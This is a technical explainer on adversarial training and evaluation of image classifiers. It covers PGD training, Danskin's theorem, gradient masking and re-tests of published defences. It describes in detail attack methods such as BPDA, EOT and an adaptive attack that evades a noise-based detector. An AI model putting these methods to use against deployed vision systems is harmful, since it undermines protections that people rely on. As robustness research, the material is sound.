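S is the set of permitted changes, for example all changes of at most ε to each pixel value, and E is the average over images x and labels y. In the inner maximisation, the attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for the change to an image that most increases the loss. In the outer minimisation, the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small. Problems of this form go back to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

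A small worst-case loss would guarantee that no attack within the budget succeeds. If the cross-entropy loss for an image stays below ln 2 (about 0.69) under every permitted change, the correct class always has more than half the probability and the prediction can't change. FGSM training fits the same formula, with a linear approximation in place of the true loss.

However, the guarantee requires the true maximum. Gradient ascent can reliably find the maximum of a concave function, but a network's loss isn't concave in δ and can have many separate peaks. Any attack may stop at a lower one. Adversarial training therefore minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss, and its usefulness depends on how far that estimate is below the true value.

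### The attack and the training loop

PGD repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest permitted one. Under the ℓ∞ norm, that means clipping each pixel value separately. The multi-step attacks that Kurakin and colleagues had tried on ImageNet were nearly the same, but PGD in the MIT version starts from a random point within the budget. One training step goes as follows:

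1. Take a batch of images and move every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, using the current weights.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken k gradient steps.
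6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the attacked images, and update the weights.

The attacked images replace the clean ones during training, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on both. The researchers used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST.

A single pixel shows what the clipping does. Suppose the budget is 8, the step size is 2 and the random starting offset is +3, all in units of 1/255, and the gradient signs over seven steps are +, +, +, +, −, + and +.

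| Step | Gradient sign | Offset before clipping | Offset after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | + | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | + | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | + | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | − | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | + | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | + | 10 | 8 |

At step 3 the pixel would land one unit beyond the budget, so the projection pulls it back to +8. At step 4 the gradient still points outward, so the pixel moves to +10 and returns to +8, leaving it unchanged. Step 6 ends exactly at the limit without clipping, and step 7 repeats step 4. The gradient's sign at +8 was positive at step 4 and negative at step 5 because the rest of the image had changed in between. If the pixel's original value were 250, it could rise only to 255, an offset of +5.

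With seven steps of 2, a pixel that starts at −8 gets no further than +6, so the attack can't always cross the whole permitted range. The random start also determines which peak the attack climbs. In the earlier one-pixel example of gradient masking, PGD with small steps finds the high peak at t = 1 from any start above the dip at t = 0.1, and those starts make up 45% of the range. Five independent runs would all miss the peak about 5% of the time. Mądry and colleagues used only one start per image during training, because each image gets a new random start every time it comes up. A dip that hides a high loss from one attack is therefore unlikely to hide it throughout training.

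A few steps seem to be enough to prevent the worst masking. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured how far the loss departs from a linear approximation within the budget, for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The departure was around 10 after training with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 with four or more. At the lower value, the gradient at an image was a fairly good guide to the loss around it.

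### Danskin's theorem

As in FGSM training, the weight update in step 6 treats the attacked image as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. A theorem that Danskin published in the 1960s justifies this, provided the attack finds the true maximum. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss within the budget for one image, and let δ* be the change that produces it. If δ* is the only such change, then

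∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

For example, let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 2, the loss is highest when δ = 1. With δ fixed at 1, the loss is θ, which has a slope of 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and its slope at θ = 2 is also 1.

The theorem assumes that the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights. Most image networks violate this assumption because they contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and max-pooling units, which output the largest of several inputs. Both put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy no volume, so training will practically never land on one.

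PGD also fails to find the exact maximum. The same researchers respond that each peak it finds is the highest point in some smaller region, so the update still lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that region. This is much weaker than protection against an attacker who can use the whole budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to adversarial training, but notes that the method works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that developers usually stop the attack early, and warns that the weight update can be misleading if the attack falls far short of the maximum. Weak attacks had already caused serious problems in FGSM training on ImageNet.

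The remaining problem arises when several changes to an input are equally damaging. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary that training against any one of them still lowers the worst-case loss, as long as the gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a counterexample that uses the same loss θδ, now at θ = 0. Every δ gives a loss of zero there, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the update lowers θ to some negative value −η. The attacker can then switch to δ = −1 and raise the loss from zero to η, whatever the step size.

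In this example θ was already at its best value, but the same thing can happen when improvement is possible. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and two attacks produce losses of a + 2b and a − 2b. Starting from b = 0, where the losses are equal, an update against the first attack with a step size of 0.1 lowers a by 0.1 and b by 0.2. The first loss falls by 0.5, but the second rises by 0.3, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering a alone would have reduced both losses.

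Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near ties are common. The MIT group found many separate changes with almost the same loss, and in such cases an ordinary weight update can reduce one loss while raising another. Latorre and colleagues designed a corrected update, which increased robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages on CIFAR-10, in networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation. PGD training still did better with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and the researchers say that current theory can't explain why. Correcting the error in the proof has therefore brought little practical benefit for standard networks.

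*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training may also never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game between attacker and classifier has a unique equilibrium that is robust. The proof assumes that each side plays its best response in turn. Developers normally change the weights only slightly after each attack, so the result may not apply to training in practice.

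Mądry and colleagues rely mainly on the steady fall in loss on attacked training images. This is weak evidence on its own, because the attack may have become weaker, as it did in FGSM training. Accuracy under longer attacks with more starting points is a better test.

### Does resisting PGD mean resisting every gradient attack?

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD can stand in for all such attacks. They observe that PGD reaches nearly the same loss from different starting points, and conjecture that no other first-order attack will find a much higher one. They also argue that first-order attacks cover what a realistic attacker can do, because practitioners solve nearly all large optimisation problems in machine learning with gradients. They compare this restriction to one in cryptography, where security proofs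 apply only to attackers with limited computing time.

To study the effect of the starting point, the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images until the loss stopped rising. The final losses formed narrow clusters without outliers, and were much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. The peaks were distinct, lying about as far apart as random points within the budget and in nearly perpendicular directions. Along a line between two peaks, the loss was lower in the middle but still well above the loss at a random point.

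This makes it unlikely that many starts lead to a much higher peak. It doesn't rule out a peak that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts would reach. The permitted region around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, or about 10⁹²⁵. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher peaks may exist but expect them to be hard to find with gradients.

Exact solvers can check this on small networks. A ReLU network is linear except where its units switch between zero and non-zero output. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) represents each switch by a variable that is 0 or 1. Given enough time, a solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Many units can't switch within a small perturbation budget, which makes the search feasible for networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at ε =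 0.1, the solver found adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images and proved the rest robust. Across the networks studied, it found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack did.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes one case in which PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts couldn't change a network's classification of a handwritten 8 at ε = 0.1. An exact solver found a change within that limit that made the network predict a 2.

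Such misses seem uncommon on networks where researchers can check for them. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compares PGD's results with tight lower bounds on robust accuracy for networks trained to be provably robust. Correcting for three known faults in PGD lowered the measured robust accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points and brought it within 0.46 points of the proven bound for one CIFAR-10 network. The main fault on CIFAR-10 was a loss of zero, which leaves no gradient to follow. On MNIST, it was points where the network is not differentiable. These networks are small and their training makes proofs easier, so PGD could miss more adversarial examples on other networks.

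The conjecture about other gradient attacks has held up less well. Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. It later became part of the AutoAttack test. On the MIT group's robust networks, they compared it with PGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. At every step size, it levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached.

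The loss an attack maximises matters more than how the attack chooses its steps. Cross-entropy loss can be higher for a correct prediction than for a wrong one. If the correct class has a probability of 12% and nine wrong classes have about 9.8% each, the loss is 2.12 and the prediction is correct. If the correct class has 49% and one wrong class has 51%, the loss is only 0.71 and the prediction is wrong. An attacker could instead maximise the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Over 43 models, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 54.84% using cross-entropy with the fixed-step version of PGD that succeeded most often, and 50.42% using the score difference with the same attack. Switching to Auto-PGD while keeping cross-entropy gave 54.00%.

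The 43 models included defences with masked gradients, so the average is weak evidence about PGD-trained networks in particular. On the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 PGD steps on the score difference and 45.8% after 20 steps on cross-entropy, so the conjecture held for the alternative loss they tried.

### Steps that go nowhere

With a fixed step size, PGD can also get stuck in a loop. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out that each PGD step depends only on the current image, so if the attack returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps forever. This often happens at the edge of the budget when the nearest adversarial example lies outside it. The attack steps past the best permitted point, then steps back.

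Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve robust models with up to 1,000 steps per image, stopping each attack when a perturbed image recurred. Stopping early did not change measured accuracy, because the remaining steps could not have changed the outcome. On one large ImageNet model, the total number of steps fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. Across the twelve models, the reduction ranged from under 2% (on two models) to 96%. Successful attacks usually needed only two or three steps. A figure such as "1,000-step PGD" can therefore greatly overstate how thoroughly the attack searched.

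The researchers dispute that Auto-PGD is generally the stronger attack. With 500 steps on each of seven models for CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100, PGD with cycle detection lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD did on five models, and by between 7 and 11 percentage points on four of those. Gaps that large are hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's tests, in which Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models with the same loss. The gaps may come from how the researchers ran Auto-PGD in the newer tests. Either set of results counts against the strict form of the conjecture, under which two first-order attacks on the same loss should not differ by so much.

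A looser version of the conjecture looks reasonable. In tests by Doldo and colleagues, plain PGD came within 1 percentage point of a more compute-intensive group of attacks on four of five ImageNet models, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, and a layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits but only 6.4% of FGSM images at ε = 0.3. After PGD training, it correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 95.6% of FGSM images. Its accuracy was then 93.2% against white-box PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% against the strongest attack, which used 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

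The extra starts lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points, even though different starts tend to reach similar losses. For an image close to being misclassified, a slightly higher loss can be enough to cause the error.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared three kinds of training on two residual networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's. All attacks in the table are white-box, with a budget of 8/255.

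| Network and training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

FGSM training again produced label leaking and gave no robustness to PGD. The wide PGD-trained network was far less accurate on FGSM images, at 56.1%, but it kept 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD, so its FGSM accuracy was closer to its real robustness than the FGSM-trained network's was. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, and 20-step PGD still succeeded on almost half of the images that the network had classified correctly.

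The attack was much weaker without access to the network's weights. Seven-step PGD lowered accuracy from 87.3% on clean images to 50.0% when the researchers computed it on the network itself (a white-box attack). Accuracy fell only to 64.2% when they computed it on a copy with the same architecture and training but different random starting weights (a transfer attack). These results showed no sign of the gradient masking that had made transfer attacks stronger than one-step white-box attacks on ImageNet.

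Outside attackers who knew less about the network did much worse. PGD computed on a PGD-trained network with the narrow architecture left 72.1% accuracy, and PGD computed on an ordinary network with the wide architecture left 86.0%, only slightly below the accuracy on clean images. An attacker therefore gained a lot by knowing that the developer had used adversarial training and imitating it. On MNIST, the 100-step attack with 20 starts left 95.7% accuracy when computed on an independently trained copy and 89.3% when computed on the network's own weights.

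### Network capacity

Separating images along with all their permitted changes is harder than separating the images alone. A straight line may divide two groups of points but still cut through the small boxes around them, which contain the changes allowed by the budget. The boundary then has to bend around the boxes, which requires a larger network.

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a small network that had two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units. They doubled its size repeatedly and trained each version separately on clean, FGSM and PGD images, with ε = 0.3 for the attacks. The loss on PGD images fell as the networks grew. The smallest networks learned to classify clean digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they predicted the same class for every image.

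The collapse makes sense as a solution to the min-max problem. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every image has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, and no attack can raise it. If a small network can't achieve a worst-case loss below 2.30 by using the image, this constant output is the better solution. This makes it more plausible that the ImageNet networks of Kurakin and colleagues were too small for multi-step training, but doesn't test it.

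On CIFAR-10, widening the layers tenfold raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, but its accuracy against 20-step PGD by only 2.1. Capacity was clearly necessary in the MNIST experiments, but the CIFAR-10 comparison gives less reason to expect that size alone would close the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Later gains came from more training data as well as larger models.

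### Why MNIST is unusually easy

Tramèr and colleagues object that a much simpler method, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, works almost as well as PGD training on MNIST. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of pixels are already exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. With rounding, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can flip only the pixels in that middle range, about 47 of 784. A network with rounded inputs and no adversarial training kept at least 88.6% accuracy under a white-box multi-step attack, close to the 89.3% that PGD training had achieved.

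The comparison isn't exact, because rounding removes the gradient, so a gradient attack may have missed some adversarial examples. But the limit on how many pixels can flip holds against any attack. No similar trick is known for photographs, whose pixel values are spread over the whole range.

The PGD-trained network seems to have learned much the same solution. Mądry and colleagues inspected its first layer and found that only three of the 32 filters were in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel x, with constants α and β. With α = 1, the filter outputs zero for every pixel below β, so an attacker can't affect the output by changing a pixel darker than β − ε. The researchers tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image. Rounding also removes small differences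 among bright pixels, which may be why it did better.

Thresholds also make the MNIST figure harder to trust. When a pixel is slightly below β, the filter's output is flat, so the pixel's gradient through the filter is zero, even though a large enough permitted change would push it above the threshold. A random start will sometimes move the pixel above β, where its gradient is nonzero, but with many such pixels PGD could miss the best combination. The 45.8% on CIFAR-10 is lower than the 89.3% on MNIST, but it is better evidence that adversarial training can work on photographs.

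### The cost of each training step

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network to update the weights on each batch. PGD training adds another pair of passes for each attack step, so training with k attack steps needs k + 1 pairs per batch. FGSM training on attacked images alone needs two pairs, while PGD training needs eight with the seven-step attack used on CIFAR-10 and 41 with the 40-step attack used on MNIST.

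The true multiple is somewhat lower. In ordinary training, the backward pass computes gradients for the weights and for each layer's output, but the attack doesn't need the weight gradients. If the forward pass and the two gradient computations each take about the same time, an attack step takes two-thirds as long as an ordinary training step. Seven-step PGD training then takes about 5.7 times as long as ordinary training, and 40-step training about 28 times.

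The need for larger networks multiplies this computation. The computation between two layers grows with the product of their widths, so making every layer ten times wider requires up to a hundred times as much, before counting the attack steps. Later researchers tried using fewer steps, sometimes only one, and found that robustness could suddenly fail. Testing also takes a lot of computation. The strongest MNIST attack computed up to 2,000 gradients per image, or 20 million for the 10,000 test images, while one pass of PGD training over the 60,000 training images needs about 2.5 million.

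## How white-box testing of defences became stricter, 2018 to 2026

By 2018, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it against PGD or a similar multi-step attack, and many reported high robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine of these defences and found that seven worked by giving the attacker useless gradients. PGD training was one of the two exceptions. Other researchers have since re-tested newer defences with stronger attacks. Most of these defences have failed, while adversarially trained networks have usually lost a few percentage points of robust accuracy.

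### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined defences accepted for the 2018 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They included those whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This excluded ensemble adversarial training, whose developers claimed only black-box robustness.

In FGSM training, a network can learn to mask its gradients because this lowers the training loss. In seven of the nine defences, the design itself caused the masking. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and describe three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is randomised. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs the image through a long loop of computation,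 which makes the gradient extremely small or large during backpropagation.

The table compares the robust accuracy the developers reported with the result of the re-test. A dash means there is no comparable figure. The perturbation budget is 0.031 per pixel value (about 8/255), except for cascade adversarial training (0.015) and for input transformations and Defense-GAN, which have ℓ2 budgets.

| Defence | Gradients | Images | Developers' figure | Re-test |
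|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
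| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | – | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| PGD training | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

The accuracy reported for PGD training held up under further testing because attackers could already follow the model's gradients. Multi-step attacks did about as well as the MIT group had reported, and the group had itself run the tests that would have exposed gradient masking. Cascade adversarial training also kept its published accuracy, but that accuracy was low compared with PGD training, which reaches over 70% at the same perturbation budget of 0.015.

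### Getting a useful gradient back

Many defences have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans or re-encodes the image x and f is an ordinary classifier. If g rounds the pixel values, a tiny change to x usually leaves g(x) as it was, and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real g on the forward pass but replaced it with a similar, smooth function on the backward pass. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A cleaning step changes the image only slightly, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. The attacker then uses

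∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), computed at u = g(x).

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth, and the loss is four times the rounded value. A pixel at 0.52 rounds to 0.5, so the loss is 2.0, and the true gradient is zero. BPDA gives a gradient of 4, so the attack raises the pixel by the full budget of 0.031, to 0.551. The pixel now rounds to 0.6, and the loss is 2.4.

Each of these gradients is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The real g has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and became many times weaker against another defence.

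For defences that make random choices, they averaged the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). With t for a random transformation of the image,

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where the sum runs over k independent draws. The averaging matters because PGD uses the sign of each gradient value. If the average slope for a pixel is 1 and single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3, one draw has the right sign 63% of the time. The average of 10 draws has the right sign 85% of the time, and the average of 100 draws almost always.

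One of the nine defences resized and padded each image at random, like the second-placed entry in the NIPS 2017 contest. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image in all ten trials.

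Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues did not fully break. It replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version finds only an approximate match, which disrupted this attack. They then used BPDA instead and succeeded on 45% of images.

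Obfuscation can also make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% for PGD training alone. They had trained the network on an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so it did not learn to resist a stronger one. Their own results had suggested that the attack was weak, because adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary PGD-trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack had.

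### Attackers who don't know about the defence

A test labelled "white-box" can still involve an attacker who does not know about the defence. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) re-tested two defences from CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Both clean an image before passing it to an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Pixel Deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. The High-level representation Guided Denoiser uses a trained network, as the winning defence in the NIPS 2017 contest did.

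The denoiser's developers had given their attacker the classifier's weights but no knowledge of the denoiser, and they acknowledged that "oblivious" would be a better name for such attacks. Because the denoiser is differentiable and makes no random choices, Athalye and Carlini could run ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, with a budget of only 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack could force any chosen wrong answer on every image. Pixel Deflection isn't differentiable, so they used BPDA. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time.

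In earlier work, Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent that could still defeat some defences. He and Athalye object to using it as a standard because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Passing an oblivious test is therefore almost no evidence that a defence is good, although failing one shows that it is bad.

### SHIELD at four levels of access

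SHIELD, a defence from 2018, shows how much a test's result depends on what the attacker knows. It divides an image into small blocks and applies JPEG compression to each at a randomly chosen quality. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and SHIELD's developers hoped that it would discard adversarial changes too. Four copies of an ImageNet classifier, each retrained on JPEG images of a different quality, then classify the compressed image by majority vote.

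SHIELD's developers had tested it against an attacker who knew the architecture but not the weights or the defence. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), Cornelius, Das and colleagues, most of whom had worked on SHIELD, repeated the test with better-informed attackers. They ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255, targeting the class to which the attacked model gave the lowest probability. To get gradients, they replaced JPEG compression with a differentiable approximation and averaged the class scores over the models and compression levels.

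| What the attacker has | SHIELD's accuracy | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| Architecture only | 38.1% | 0% |
| Architecture and defence, with four self-trained models | 21.4% | 0% |
| The same knowledge, plus the weights of one of the four models | 20.3% | – |
| Everything | 1.7% | 64.3% |

SHIELD gives no protection against an attacker with full access, though it would look partly successful if tested only against the first attacker. Even without a leak, an attacker who learns that the system uses JPEG compression can do much of the damage by training similar models. Attacks using just one self-trained model lowered accuracy to 30.3%.

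Without the weights, the attacker could cause errors but never the specific error intended. This matters if the attacker needs a targeted attack, for example to log in as a particular user, but not if passing as any authorised user is enough. All the attacks in the table were targeted, so attacks that aimed for any error would probably have reduced accuracy further.

Cornelius and colleagues also trained the four models from scratch instead of retraining them from one network. This made the models' weights less alike, and the success rate of targeted attacks with full access fell from 64.3% to 48.9%. Accuracy was still only 2.2%, so the change gives almost no protection against an attacker who will accept any misclassification.

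The original evaluation of SHIELD was also flawed because its code cropped every image to the centre during testing, and the attacks did not account for this. Cornelius noticed that his adversarial images worked against his own copy of SHIELD but not against the public code. Further tests showed that the cropping had contributed significantly to the robustness the developers reported.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

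A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the tester made a mistake. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist to help distinguish the two, based on errors they had seen in published work. Several checks compare results that should fall in a known order if the attacks are working.

| What should happen | Why |
|---|---|
| Multi-step attacks beat one-step attacks | More steps should find a higher loss, so a worse result suggests that the attack got stuck |
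| A larger budget raises the success rate | Every change that the smaller budget allows is still available |
| With an unlimited budget, the attack always succeeds | The attacker could replace the picture with a different one |
| White-box attacks beat transfer attacks and attacks without gradients | The white-box attacker has more information |
| Random noise does worse than a gradient attack, even with 10,000 tries per image | Random directions are rarely harmful |
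| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The attack has already done what it can |

Testers should compare attacks on each image as well as on average. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another fools it on images 31 to 80. Each attack alone reduces accuracy to 50%. An attacker who tries both reduces it to 20%, which is the figure the developer should report.

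Carlini and colleagues also advise against testing only with the attack used in training, because the model may have adapted to that particular attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one but still succeeds.

The checklist comes with a warning against following it blindly. A useless defence could probably pass every item, and some of the strongest defences, including PGD training, don't satisfy all of them. A tester can use the checks to detect a failed attack, but not to choose which attack to try next.

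### A PGD-retrained model tested with FGSM

One of the strictest rules on the list is never to rely on FGSM alone, but some researchers still do. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (Bouras, Korontanis et al., 2026) describes a system that automatically retrains a classifier after an attack. It uses Kubeflow, an open-source platform for training and running models on a computer cluster. The attacker is an insider who copies an MNIST classifier from shared storage and uses it to make FGSM images. When accuracy falls by more than 5%, the system retrains the classifier on images from a 20-step PGD attack.

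FGSM with a budget of 0.25 reduced the original classifier's accuracy to 33.4%. After retraining at the same budget, the classifier got 89.4% of those images right. When Bouras and colleagues computed new FGSM images on the retrained classifier, its accuracy was 83.3%. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.8%.

Retraining improved accuracy against FGSM with little loss of clean accuracy. The white-box attack lowered accuracy more than the transferred images did, as expected. But the classifier's robust accuracy is unknown, because nobody ran a multi-step attack on it. Some FGSM-trained networks have done well against FGSM and then misclassified every PGD image. PGD training makes such a large gap unlikely, but the MIT group's PGD-trained MNIST network was still about 6 percentage points less accurate against the strongest PGD attack than against FGSM. The retrained classifier was less accurate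 than that network against FGSM, even though the attack had a smaller perturbation budget, so its accuracy against PGD could be much lower than 83.3%.

The training attack may also have been weaker than its stated budget. Twenty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.20, so unless the attack began at a random point, training at budgets of 0.25 and 0.30 never produced the largest permitted changes. A PGD test with more steps would have taken little extra work, since the researchers already had the attack in their training code. An insider who could copy the first model could probably also copy the retrained one and then run PGD on it.

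### Adaptive attacks on thirteen more defences

By 2020, nearly all developers tested their new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, whereas almost none had in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported attacks on thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences that substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. The researchers sent the results to the defences' developers, who all accepted that the attacks worked, except for one group that didn't reply.

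Breaking these defences required no new techniques. The developers had typically tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without considering how to make it work on their own. Three of the cases show what this approach can miss.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down, and the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the developers claimed an accuracy of 13.1% for this defence alone and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0% for the defence alone and 0.16% with adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding,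 adding the defence had destroyed the robustness that adversarial training provides on its own.

"The Odds are Odd" is a detector. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores change unusually, and its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. The detector can recognise both. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searched for a permitted change that would give the attacked image x′ the same scores z, by minimising

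‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖².

The detector caught only 17% of these attacks, or 10% in a slower version with ten sources of noise. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

A third defence, based on generative models, made so many random choices that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unmodified images on each try. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence made a mistake. One sign that the developers' own attacks had failed was that accuracy on MNIST stayed above 0% at a budget of 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, so no classifier can do better than chance.

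Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with a simple attack on the whole defence and adding complexity only if it fails. They put most of their effort into choosing the loss function, which should be higher whenever the attack is closer to success. With a poorly chosen loss, an attack can fail even if it finds the exact maximum. They also caution against relying on transfer attacks, since even the best typically succeed less than half the time. A transfer attack therefore can't usually disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

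The main conclusion of "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) is that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be tailored to a particular defence. Within a few weeks, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, an automatic test that became the standard.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would work without tuning, so that different researchers would get comparable results. AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings for every model:

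1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that compares class scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

With z(y) for the correct class's score and z₁, z₂, z₃ for the three highest scores in order, the DLR loss is

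DLR = −(z(y) − highest wrong-class score) / (z₁ − z₃).

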